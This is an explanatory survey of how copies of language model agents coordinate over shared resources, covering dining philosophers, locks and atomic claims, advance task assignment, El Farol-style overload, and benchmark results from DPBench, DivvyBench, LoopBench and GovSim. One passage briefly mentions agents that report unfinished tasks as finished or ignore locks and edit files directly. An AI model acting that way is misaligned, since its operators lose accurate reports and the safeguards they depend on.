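### Random choice among neighbours

Sometimes an agent must differ only from certain others, such as those that edit the same files. Computer scientists model this as graph colouring, in which neighbouring points on a network must get different colours. In a simple randomised method, each uncoloured point picks at random from the colours that its neighbours have not kept. It keeps its choice if no neighbour picked the same colour in that round, and otherwise tries again in the next round.

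If there are twice as many colours as any point has neighbours, each uncoloured point has at least a 50 percent chance of getting its final colour in each round. Suppose a point has up to d neighbours, of which u are still uncoloured. The other neighbours have taken at most d − u of the 2d colours, leaving at least d + u. The uncoloured neighbours can block at most u of those, which is never more than half. With 1,000 points, the chance that any is still uncoloured after 20 rounds is less than 1 in 1,000. Deterministic rules in which each point greedily takes the best colour have no such guarantee. They provably fail on symmetric rings, so *LoopBench* leaves them out of its comparison.

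### The dining philosophers

Harder problems arise when an agent needs two resources at once. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set the standard example as an exam question in 1965, and the usual reference is his *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971). In its familiar form, five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down afterwards.

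Suppose each philosopher picks up the left fork, waits for the right one and then eats. If all five start together, each takes a left fork and waits for one a neighbour is holding. None will let go before eating, so they wait forever. This is a deadlock, a state in which each agent holds something another needs and none can proceed. Telling the philosophers to put their forks down after five minutes and try again doesn't help if they all do so at the same time.

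A deadlock requires a circle of agents, each waiting for the next. In the dining philosophers problem, one way to prevent this is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have every philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. A philosopher holding one fork can then wait only for a higher-numbered one. A circle of waiting philosophers is therefore impossible, because the fork numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to the starting number.

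Four of the philosophers still pick up the fork on the same side first. The fifth sits between forks 5 and 1, and so starts on the other side. Reversing the order in which one philosopher picks up the forks therefore has the same effect as numbering them.

Dijkstra called this solution "ugly" because the order of the resources is arbitrary, and would accept it only if waits were extremely rare and short. It can cause more waiting than necessary. If philosophers 1, 2 and 3 each hold one fork and philosopher 4 holds two, only philosopher 4 can eat, although the table has enough forks for two people. A slow philosopher may also repeatedly lose out to a quick neighbour. Agents also have to know in advance what they will need, because one that holds files 3 and 5 and then discovers it needs file 2 must release both and start again.

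Copies may avoid this kind of deadlock more easily than varied agents do, provided the resources have fixed names. The name "my left fork" isn't fixed, because it refers to a different fork for each of the five philosophers. But if two copies each need files A and B, and both request A first, one gets it and the other waits without holding either file. A deadlock would require one copy to start with B. Because copies tend to choose alike, they tend to follow the fixed order without being given one, as long as they all see the files in the same order.

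Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin (1981) found a solution to the dining philosophers problem in which all the philosophers follow the same rule. Each flips a coin to decide which fork to pick up first. A philosopher who gets that fork but finds the other one taken puts the first fork down and flips again. If all five flip at once, they choose the same side with probability 1/16. In every other case, at least one of them can get a second fork and eat. The group therefore keeps making progress with probability 1, although an individual philosopher could still go hungry. Lehmann and Rabin prevented that in a second version, in which philosophers defer to hungry neighbours.

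### Atomic claims and locks

The philosophers could also hire a waiter who lets no more than four of them sit at once. With a seat empty, at least one of them can always get two forks. The waiter is an arbiter, something outside the competing agents that decides between them.

In software, the simplest way to break a tie is with a shared record that supports atomic claims. Suppose each task in a list has an "owner" field, and an agent claims a task by checking that the field is empty and then writing its name. Two agents can both find the field empty before either writes, and both then act as the owner. An operation called compare-and-swap prevents this by combining the check with the write. It replaces the field's value only if that value still matches the one the agent expects, and reports whether it succeeded. The database or processor carries out these operations one at a time, so exactly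 one agent succeeds.

An atomic claim works even if the copies are identical and deterministic, because they don't have to choose differently. Afterward, the winner's context differs from the others' because its claim succeeded and theirs failed, but the losers may still be identical to one another. If 30 copies rank 30 tasks in the same order and all try for the best one left, they will make 435 failed claims before each has a task.

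A queue avoids this waste by giving the next task on the list to each agent that asks, so 30 agents make 30 requests. A shared counter does the same for names by giving each agent the next number. Alistarh and colleagues' results imply that a deterministic operation on such a counter or queue can take a number of steps proportional to the number of competing processes. These steps matter for processors that perform millions of operations a second, but they are negligible for agents that spend seconds or minutes on each action.

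If an agent crashes while holding a lock, no other agent can ever use the locked resource. So engineers often give locks an expiry time, which the holder can extend while still working.

Expiry causes a different problem when an agent is slow rather than crashed. Suppose agent A takes a 10-minute lock on a file and then spends 12 minutes waiting for a test to finish. Agent B takes the lock after 10 minutes and starts editing. Two minutes later, A saves its own version without detecting that its lock has expired. A longer expiry time makes this less likely but keeps the file locked for longer after a crash. A safer solution is to give each lock a higher number than the last and have the storage system reject any change that carries an old number.

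If an agent takes a task from a queue and does not report back in time, the queue gives the task to another agent, and both may complete it. This is harmless if the task is to run a test, but a payment could be sent twice.

An arbiter is also a single point of failure, since no agent can claim anything while the arbiter is down. Engineers reduce the risk by running several copies of it, but those copies then have to agree on which of them is in charge. They can because engineers give each one a different number.

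### Assigning tasks in advance

Numbered agents can divide tasks without first claiming them. A hash function turns a task's name into a large number that looks random but is always the same for that name. If there are 30 agents, numbered 0 to 29, each agent can divide this number by 30 and take the task if the remainder matches its own number. Every agent works out the same assignment without sending a message.

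Agents can divide tasks by hashing each task's ID, dividing the result by the number of agents, and using the remainder to choose which agent takes the task. This spreads the work unevenly. If 30 agents divide 30 tasks this way, an average of about 11 will have nothing to do, while others have two or more tasks. Adding one agent also changes the remainders and moves about 97 percent of the tasks. Engineers usually avoid this reshuffling by scoring every pairing of task and agent with the hash function and giving each task to the agent with the highest score. A new agent then takes over only the tasks on which it scores highest, about 3 percent of the total. With either method, a crashed agent's tasks remain undone until the other agents remove it from their lists. If those lists differ, two agents may take the same task, or none may take it.

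*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to divide work among language model agents. Teams of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 worked on programming projects with 20 parts each. In one experiment the researchers assigned the parts in advance, and in the other the agents claimed parts themselves while exchanging messages. The table shows the medians across runs.

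| Measure | Assigned in advance | Claimed by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time taken by the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The teams that divided the work themselves were typically slower than one agent working alone. Their members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work and started parts that depended on unfinished ones. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without completing anything. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could pick up work a slow one had not reached.

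The experiment doesn't show that advance assignment is better than atomic claims. The agents' claims evidently did not lock the files, since two agents could still overwrite each other. Advance assignment also had an advantage because the researchers already knew all the parts and how they depended on one another, which somebody has to work out first in a real project.

### What carries over to language model agents

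Angluin's theorem covers deterministic processes, so it doesn't strictly apply to copies that sample their answers. But tie-breaking methods based on chance assume fair coins. GPT-4o's coin flips came up heads 85 percent of the time in Jang and colleagues' tests. With that bias, two copies would need an average of 3.9 rounds to elect a leader, compared with 2 for a fair coin. If they picked waiting times from 1 to 10 as unevenly as GPT-4o picked numbers in that range, they would need about 17 attempts on average to separate, compared with 1.1 if every waiting time were equally likely.

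The classical proofs also assume that a program follows its instructions every time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that guarantees based on deterministic behaviour hold only on average for language model agents. For example, if an operator tells 30 agents to take the task that matches their number, and each independently obeys with probability 0.99, the chance that all 30 obey is 74 percent. With a probability of 0.95, it falls to 21 percent.

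Messages between language model agents are also less reliable than those between ordinary programs. Programs use a fixed format, so a message is either valid or not. Agents write in natural language, and the meaning of an agreement can gradually change as they restate it, even if no single message contains an obvious error.

Agents can also fail in ways that the standard remedies do not detect. An expiring lock handles an agent that stops responding, but not one that reports an unfinished task as finished, because that agent releases the lock normally and the queue marks the task as done. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that traditional models of distributed systems often assume well-defined kinds of failure.

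Remedies that run in ordinary software keep their guarantees as long as agents can't bypass them. A lock is little use if an agent can ignore it and edit the file directly, so the editing tool has to check the lock. Metcalfe and Boggs faced a similar problem, because a machine could take over the cable by refusing to wait longer after collisions. They put the waiting rule into low-level software on every machine rather than relying on users to be considerate.

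## Can language model copies divide resources among themselves?

Several groups of researchers have tested whether language model agents can divide resources by their own choices, without external mechanisms such as locks, queues and atomic claims. Copies that knew only the rules of the task often collided. They rarely collided when they all had the same instructions for dividing the work and each had a name or number indicating which part to take.

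### Language models as dining philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns the dining philosophers problem into a test for language models. All the philosophers in an episode run on the same model and are always hungry. At each step, a philosopher can pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A philosopher that gets both forks eats and then returns them automatically. Each philosopher knows only which forks it holds and whether the two beside it are free. They all choose at the same time, and if two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

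A deadlock occurs when every philosopher holds exactly one fork, which can happen only if they all hold the left fork or all hold the right one. Five copies that all reach to the same side first therefore deadlock at once. The episode then ends, so the test does not show whether a philosopher would have solved the problem by putting a fork down.

The table shows how often groups of five deadlocked when they could not send messages.

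| Player | Episodes | Deadlocked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 30 | 13% | 5–30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 59–88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% |

All five models deadlocked more often than players that picked their actions at random, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. The samples are also too small to rank models with similar rates, such as Claude and Grok.

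A transcript from a dining philosophers game with three copies of GPT-5.2 shows how good reasoning can cause a deadlock. All three decided to follow a consistent order and pick up the right fork first. This resembles the standard solution of numbering the forks and picking up the lower-numbered one first, but "the right fork" is a different fork for each philosopher, so each ended up holding one fork and none could get a second.

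Smaller groups deadlock more easily because fewer agents have to make the same choice. If each philosopher reaches right with probability 0.9, the chance that all reach to the same side is 73 percent for three philosophers, 59 percent for five and 35 percent for ten. With three philosophers, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95 percent of episodes, but random play also deadlocked in about 60 percent. Hasan and BusiReddyGari therefore left three-philosopher groups out of their revised paper.

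They also tried a version in which the philosophers take turns and see the result of each move. GPT-5.2, Llama and Gemini never deadlocked, but Claude did in 60 percent of episodes and Grok in 25 percent. Claude's philosophers spent about 36 percent of their moves waiting, compared with 11 percent for Gemini's, and often ran out of time before anyone had eaten. The benchmark counts this as a deadlock, although it is closer to excessive yielding. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo driverless cars doing something similar at a narrow passage, where each yielded to the other.

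The results for taking turns may also look better than they should. The low number of meals suggests that each step in this version covers only one philosopher's move. If so, each philosopher had only six moves, which left few chances for deadlock.

### What stopped the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. In every case the philosophers acted at the same moment.

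| Change | Deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Remove the stated goals, including avoiding deadlock | 100% | 0 |
| Remember the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Predict the neighbours' actions first | 5% | 0.59 |
| Sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
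| Choose the first fork by philosopher number | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

Most of these figures come from 20 episodes, so a result of 0 percent is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent. The large differences are still clear.

One round of messages made little difference to Gemini, but GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25 to 65 percent. In the original version of the test, messages arrived one step late, after the sender had acted. GPT-5.2 also did what it had announced only 29 percent of the time. Three rounds let philosophers respond to one another's plans before anyone reached for a fork, but required four to five times as many model calls.

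Angluin proved that more messages cannot help deterministic processes that are identical in every respect. The extra rounds could help here because the philosophers had different names and sampled their answers at temperature 0.7, so their messages could differ. Once two messages differ, the philosophers can use the difference to decide who should wait.

The prompt about predicting neighbours also suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to reach for a fork at the same time, so some of its effect may have come from that advice. Simply telling the philosophers to wait sometimes prevented deadlock too, but they ate less than half as many meals.

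The most productive rule for five philosophers had even-numbered ones start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. The group ate 22 meals in each of the 20 episodes, which suggests that the copies followed the rule consistently despite random sampling. However, they shared the meals less evenly than under any other change. The original prompt also named the philosophers, but the names did not prevent deadlock until the copies were given a rule for using them.

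Using a larger group is not much of a remedy, although it reduces deadlocks. Increasing the group from five to ten cut the deadlock rate from 77 to 17 percent for Llama and from 13 percent to zero for random play. The rate fell because all the agents are less likely to get stuck at once in a larger group, even though the copies are just as alike. An agent that never eats does not count as a deadlock if another agent can eat.

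In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari attributed the deadlocks to fundamental limits on how language models coordinate. In the June revision, they instead blamed the protocol, which made similar agents commit at the same moment with nothing to distinguish them. The Gemini results support the new explanation, since adding one paragraph cut that model's deadlock rate from 90 percent to zero. But the protocol can't be the whole explanation, because deadlock rates ranged from 25 to 90 percent across five models using the same protocol. A symmetric protocol makes deadlock possible, and the similarity of a model's choices affects how often it happens. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the prompt rules and extra message rounds only on Gemini, so other models may not benefit as much.

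### Why predicting a copy fails

Avoiding deadlock requires only that one agent act differently. Dividing a list of tasks is harder because the agents must repeatedly choose different tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested this in DivvyBench, where two copies have ten steps to take eight targets. The targets are coloured balls on a table, areas to survey or places to search in a home. The agents act at the same time and cannot send messages. They are told in their prompts that one is the leader and the other the follower, and that they reason in exactly the same way.

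The two agents can take a competitive target only if exactly one of them chooses it, and a cooperative target only if both choose it in the same step. A mixed episode has four targets of each type, and the agents succeed only if they take all eight in time.

The table shows success rates for two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with different reasoning instructions, over 150 episodes per setting.

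| Instruction | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Choose what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| Predict the other agent | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Copies that try to avoid a collision by predicting each other's choices can still collide, because they tend to make the same prediction. If each expects the other to take red, the first ball on the list, both choose blue, the second, and collide. Both predictions are wrong because each agent assumed the other was not making predictions.

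This problem disappears if the agents need to choose the same target. Each predicts red and then chooses red, so both predictions are correct. In the tests, agents predicted their partner's choice correctly more than 90 percent of the time with cooperative targets and about 30 percent of the time with competitive ones. Seeing the partner's past choices did not improve their predictions. Two more elaborate methods, which inferred the partner's intentions or tested hypotheses about its strategy, were also right about 30 percent of the time after the first step.

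A wrong prediction can still help if it leads the agents to different targets. Telling agents to make predictions raised the success rate from 41 to 73 percent with competitive targets, but lowered it from 97 to 87 percent with cooperative ones.

Choosing targets uniformly at random would beat all the existing methods on competitive targets, but it would almost never complete the cooperative task, because the agents would have to pick the same target eight times.

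### How Theory of Scene works

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Theory of Scene, replaces prediction with a fixed series of questions about the situation, which the agent answers in a single reply.

1. **State.** Which targets remain, and what can the agent do now?
2. **Role.** Do the agents have separate parts of the work already, or could they all go for the same targets?
3. **Task.** Does each target need all the agents, only one, or a sequence of actions by different agents?
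4. **Plan.** If nobody has divided the work yet, put the targets in an order that every agent can work out. Send everyone to the first target that needs them all, and split the targets that need only one according to the agents' roles.
5. **Action.** Carry out this agent's part of the plan.

In one mixed episode, the red, blue, green and yellow balls were heavy and needed both agents, while the orange, purple, pink and brown balls were light and needed one. The plan was for both agents to take the heavy balls in order. At the fifth step, the leader took orange, the first light ball, and the follower could choose from the other three.

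The prompt largely tells the agents how to divide the work, although the method's name suggests that they discover this themselves. The prompt instructs them to order the targets and take a share according to their role. The agents still have to recognise which rule applies, choose the same order and agree on which share belongs to the leader. The method therefore resembles the fork rule in DPBench, but its wording is general enough to cover tasks that require agreement as well as division.

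The question about what each target needs mattered most. Without it, success in mixed episodes fell from 99 to 18 percent. Removing the question about roles had almost no effect in DivvyBench, as long as the agents kept their leader and follower labels.

Yuan and colleagues also added the role and task instructions to the prediction method. Success rose to 89 percent with competitive targets but fell to 69 percent with cooperative ones. The agents now had nearly the same information as under Theory of Scene, but each still chose its actions in response to a prediction, and the agents' predictions could differ.

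For competitive targets alone, Theory of Scene is only a small improvement over random choice. It wastes 15 percent of the steps, while random choice would waste about a quarter. Its main advantage is that the same instructions also let the agents meet when they need to.

### A rule needs a label, and a label needs a rule

The most informative experiment kept the Theory of Scene instructions the same and changed only what distinguished the two agents. The table shows success with competitive targets.

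| Difference between the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| An index, A0 or A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader or follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The agents succeeded in one of 150 episodes when they had identical descriptions and ran at temperature 0. They had detailed instructions for dividing the targets but no way to tell which share was theirs. The same agents succeeded every time with cooperative targets because they did not need to differ.

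In the coloured-ball scenario at temperature 0, agents without instructions for dividing competitive targets never finished, whether or not the prompt labelled them leader and follower. Their reasoning led them to the same obvious ball, and they changed their choices in the same way after a collision.

Raising the temperature barely helped agents without labels. They succeeded about 12 percent of the time, far less often than they would have by choosing at random, probably because the instructions led both agents to the same share. A rule for dividing work can therefore make collisions more likely if the copies cannot tell themselves apart.

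An index and a leader or follower label carry the same one bit of information, but the index was slightly less reliable at temperature 0, perhaps because "leader" makes it more obvious who should take the first target. Some randomness eliminated the difference, presumably by keeping the agents from repeating the same misunderstanding at every step.

### Different lists, partners and team sizes

Agents can also differ in what they see. Yuan and colleagues reversed or shuffled one agent's list of targets and told both agents that their lists might be in different orders. Agents told simply to take the most useful action tended to start at the top of their own lists, so the change separated them. Their success with competitive targets rose from 41 percent to between 92 and 95 percent, but their success with cooperative targets fell from 97 percent to less than 1 percent.

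An operator who only needs copies to divide a list could therefore give each copy the list in a different order. This is simpler than Theory of Scene and nearly as effective, but it would be a poor choice for a task that also requires the copies to meet.

When the lists differed, Theory of Scene kept its 99 percent success rate with competitive targets and achieved 92 to 93 percent with cooperative ones. With mixed targets, its success rate fell to 81 to 83 percent. The agents often solved the problem by sorting the names alphabetically, which gave them the same order even when their lists differed. They did this in about 62 to 65 percent of decisions in the coloured-ball scenario.

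Replacing one copy with a different model helped the agents less than might be expected. When one agent ran on Google's Gemma-4-26B, success with competitive targets rose from 41 to 53 percent under the simplest instructions and from 73 to 79 percent under prediction. Pairs using Theory of Scene succeeded every time. When the second model was the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, Theory of Scene averaged 98 percent success across the three settings, and prediction averaged 66 percent.

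Giving two copies of the same model different instructions separated them well in only one of two arrangements. When agent A0 was told to take the most useful action and A1 to predict its partner, they succeeded with competitive targets 97 percent of the time. With the instructions swapped, they succeeded 74 percent of the time, about as often as when both were told to predict. Only the pairing of labels with instructions differed, so the labels probably affected the agents' choices too.

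Theory of Scene remained nearly perfect in teams of two to five. Under the other methods, larger teams did worse with cooperative targets because every agent had to choose the same one. If each agent chooses that target with probability 0.95, a team of two succeeds 90 percent of the time and a team of five 77 percent. Team size had no consistent effect with competitive targets, since agents that avoided a collision could still take something.

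Yuan and colleagues repeated the main test on three other models. Theory of Scene averaged at least 98 percent on each. Copies told to take the most useful action succeeded with competitive targets 93 percent of the time on GPT-OSS-20B but less than half the time on the other two, so the need for a rule depends on the model. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models, and they turned off the model's thinking mode in the main experiments. More capable models that reason for longer might work out a rule themselves.

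### Sharing a pool or a kitchen

The method also worked in two existing tests. In GovSim, five agents share a pool of 100 units, such as fish in a lake. Each round, every agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to the original 100. The agents can keep the pool full by taking 50 units in total, or ten each. The game ends after 12 rounds, or earlier if the pool falls below five units.

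With Theory of Scene, the pool lasted 85 percent of the 12 rounds on average, compared with 32 percent when agents predicted one another's behavior. Agents that expected the others to take too much treated this as a reason to take more themselves. Some agents with simpler instructions correctly calculated that half the pool could be taken safely, but did not account for the four other agents making the same calculation.

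Theory of Scene did not prevent every collapse. The agents occasionally divided the whole pool instead of the half they could safely take, and a single such round ended the game. With 100 agents, the safe share is half a unit each, but agents can take only whole units, so they cannot divide it evenly. Half the agents would have to take one unit and the other half none, which requires a new way to tell them apart.

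In Overcooked, two agents prepare dishes in a kitchen where only one agent can use each piece of equipment at a time. The agents delivered an average of 3.7 dishes per episode with Theory of Scene, 3.1 with prediction and 2.4 with the simplest instructions. The advantage may be smaller here because the agents can already work out much of who should do what next from the recipe.

### Learning to wait

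*LoopBench*, the two-colour ring game, tests less directly whether models can find their own way to separate. With an odd number of agents (3, 5 or 11), at least one pair of neighbours must share a colour, so the aim is to reach a single conflict and stay there.

Agents that only avoid their neighbours' colours can get stuck in a loop. If all the agents are red, they all switch to blue, and then all switch back. The private notes can help them escape, because each agent can record the pattern and read it in the next round.

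OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used its notes to develop a better strategy. Its agents started by avoiding their neighbours' colours, then wrote that an agent in conflict should wait a turn to see whether its neighbours changed colour. In one ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept switching, and one step later only one conflict remained. Waiting helped because the agents did not all do it at the same time, which would have left every colour unchanged.

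The table shows how close each group came to the best possible result, averaged over five runs of 15 steps. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting position, and 100 means the group had only one conflict throughout.

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Random choice | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| Update with a 30% chance each step | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |

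The o3 model did much better than the small GPT-4.1 Nano, but only slightly better than random choice in the two smaller rings. In all three rings, it did worse than a simple program that gave each agent a 30 percent chance of updating its colour at each step. Its advantage was that it rarely disturbed a good arrangement once it had found one.

Other models may be able to follow a strategy they cannot discover. The smaller o3-mini consistently failed to escape the loop in a ring of three, but succeeded in two of three trials when its prompt included notes from a successful o3 run. In a separate small test, GPT-5.1 found a stronger rule. It proposed in a note that when all the agents kept choosing the same colour, the one with the lowest ID should switch and the others should stay. The agents' prompts had included their IDs from the start, but GPT-5.1 came up with the rule for using them itself.

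### Ranks drawn at random

Sometimes copies have no names, or an operator does not want to maintain a list of them. Patil and colleagues' agents, which are small trained networks rather than language models, create their own labels by ranking themselves with random numbers. Each agent ignores lower-ranked agents when deciding what to do, so the highest-ranked agent acts independently and the others adjust to those above them.

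Ranks prevented collisions every time with three agents and three actions, as they did in the two-player anti-coordination game. Without ranks, the agents always collided if each took its most probable action. When three agents sampled their actions instead, they avoided collisions 22 percent of the time, the rate expected from random choice.

When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, the agents did no better than chance. Noise may make two agents differ, but a shared ranking also lets each agent predict what the other will do. The researchers also prove that if identical players each share a string of random bits, they cannot do better than to rank themselves by those strings.

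Ranks are unnecessary when the environment already separates the agents. In a game where food kept reappearing in random places, agents did about equally well with and without ranks, because each was in a different position. Ranks mattered more when agents faced a situation they had not trained on. After training on a small battle in a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, ranked agents won half of the larger battles they were tested on. Agents without ranks, or with dropout instead, won none. However, ranks lowered the win rate in the original battle from 100 percent to 83 percent.

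Learning to use the ranks can also be difficult. With five agents and five actions, random choices succeed less than 4 percent of the time, so the agents rarely received a reward to learn from, and training failed. A language model could avoid this problem if its prompt explained how to use the ranks.

### When prediction is enough

Prediction nearly eliminated deadlock in DPBench, but more than a quarter of competitive episodes in DivvyBench still went unfinished. DivvyBench requires more variation in the agents' choices. Suppose each agent makes the common choice with probability 0.7 and the alternative with probability 0.3. Five philosophers would all reach to the same side in 17 percent of rounds. Two agents dividing targets would choose different targets in 42 percent of steps. They need to do so four times in ten steps, so they would finish about two-thirds of the time.

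Telling agents to wait has the same strengths and weaknesses as telling them to predict each other's choices. It works if some agents wait while others act, but it is less likely to work as more separations are needed. Neither prediction nor waiting determines in advance which agent should do what.

A shared rule and a distinguishing label let the agents separate at every step without relying on luck. They may still collide if an agent misreads the rule or interprets it differently from the others. The rule can come from the prompt, as in Theory of Scene, or from the model, as in GPT-5.1's note. The label can be a name, an index or a random number. Yuan and colleagues did not test random numbers as labels, but their results with A0 and A1 suggest that language model agents could use them. Ordinary software would have to draw the numbers, and every agent would have to see how its own number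 compares with the rest.

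## What happens when many copies use a resource with limited capacity?

Each copy can use a rule and a label to determine which item to take. But a shared resource such as a server may have no separate items to assign. Any agent can use it, and the group needs to keep the number of users close to the resource's capacity.

### The El Farol bar problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the standard model of this problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to a bar modeled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. The people cannot consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks.

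Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong because everyone acts on it. If all 100 expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, but it is empty if they all expect a crowd and stay at home.

Arthur simulated the problem with several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each simulated person got a random handful of rules and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept changing but averaged 60. When most people's rules predicted a crowd, few people came, and rules that predicted low attendance became more credible.

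This balance depends on people having different rules. If everyone had the same ones, they would all find the same rule most accurate and follow it, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week. Copies of a language model that read the same attendance record are close to this case.

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the El Farol bar problem into the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players choose between two rooms, and those in the less crowded room win. Challet, Marsili and Ottino showed in *Shedding light on El Farol* (2004) that many results about the minority game also apply to the bar problem.

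Savit, Manuca and Riolo (1997), in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated the game with players that each held two random strategies. A strategy is a table that gives a room to choose after each possible sequence of recent winning rooms. Suppose room 1 wins after a particular sequence. Every strategy that gave room 1 for that sequence gains a point, so the next time the sequence occurs, a player chooses room 0 only if both its strategies give room 0. About 75 percent of the players therefore crowd into room 1 and lose.

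This happens when players remember only a few rounds, because few strategies are then possible and many players hold similar ones. With 101 players and a memory of six rounds, attendance varied less than it would have if everyone had flipped a coin. Johnson, Hart and Hui (1998), in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, explain that some players then hold only poor strategies, which send them to the opposite room from the crowd. They also calculate that the variance of attendance is N/4 if N players flip separate coins and about N²/4 if they all follow one strategy. For 100 players, those variances give standard deviations of 5 and 50.

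### How correlation causes overload

Most groups fall between these extremes. Suppose each of N agents goes with probability p, and the choices of any two agents have correlation r. One agent's choice, counted as 1 for going and 0 for staying away, has variance p(1 − p). The variance of total attendance is the sum of these N variances plus a covariance of r × p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents:

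Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) applies this formula to AI agents. The table shows the results for 100 agents that each go with probability 0.5 to a resource that can serve 60. Average attendance is 50 in every row. The overload rates in the first three rows use the normal approximation.

| Correlation between agents | Standard deviation of attendance | Rounds with more than 60 agents |
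|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 16.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 50 | 50% |

Even a small correlation matters because it applies to 9,900 ordered pairs of agents. At a correlation of 0.1, an operator would need capacity for about 84 agents instead of 60 to bring the chance of overload back to 2 percent.

A larger system doesn't solve the problem either. If 10,000 agents shared a capacity of 6,000 and chose independently, they would almost never overload it, because their choices would average out. But with a correlation of 0.1 between their choices, they would overload it 26 percent of the time.

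The 26 percent is only an approximation, because the overload rate also depends on how the correlation arises. If all 100 agents copy a single coin flip in a random 10 percent of rounds and choose independently in the rest, the correlation is 0.1 and they overload the resource in about 7 percent of rounds. If every agent instead goes with probability 0.66 in half the rounds and 0.34 in the other half, the correlation is still 0.1, but the overload rate is about 43 percent.

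That second pattern is more likely for copies. In any round, copies with the same context go with the same probability, q, and software draws each copy's choice separately. If q never changes, the choices are uncorrelated and the group is safe as long as q is low enough. If q changes with a shared history, the choices are correlated across rounds, with a correlation equal to the variance of q divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average of q.

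For example, copies might go with probability 0.9 after a quiet week and 0.1 after a crowded one. About 90 would come one week and 10 the next. The bar would be overcrowded every other week, even though the average of 50 looks safe, because the correlation between the copies' choices is 0.64. Each copy responds sensibly to the record, but all the others respond in the same way.

### What happens when copies read the same input

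Experiments on recent models have produced correlations this large. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, four agents running on the same model separately decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of them did. The prompt also contained an identifier, a long random code irrelevant to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually behaved as though they converted the code to a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

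When each agent had its own identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choice. When all four agents shared one identifier, 91 percent of the Sol groups and 88 percent of the Gemini groups were unanimous, while independent choices would produce about 20 percent. The average participation rate was unchanged, but the average squared error was 3.5 to 3.8 times as large as with independent choices. By the variance formula, that implies a correlation between agents' choices of 0.83 to 0.93.

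Different identifiers do not always prevent collisions, because some common types begin with the time of creation, so those created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. All of these identifiers fell in the lowest third, and about 95 percent of the agents took part. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly. Among groups with a shared identifier, 61 percent of Sol's and 69 percent of Gemini's were still unanimous.

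The same researchers tested a resource with a fixed capacity in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Agents sent jobs to two simulated servers, A, which could complete six jobs per round, and B, which could complete two. In one test, 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, which completed six jobs. The ten whose jobs were rejected switched to B, which completed two. The remaining eight went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups, and groups that did not see the counts finished sooner.

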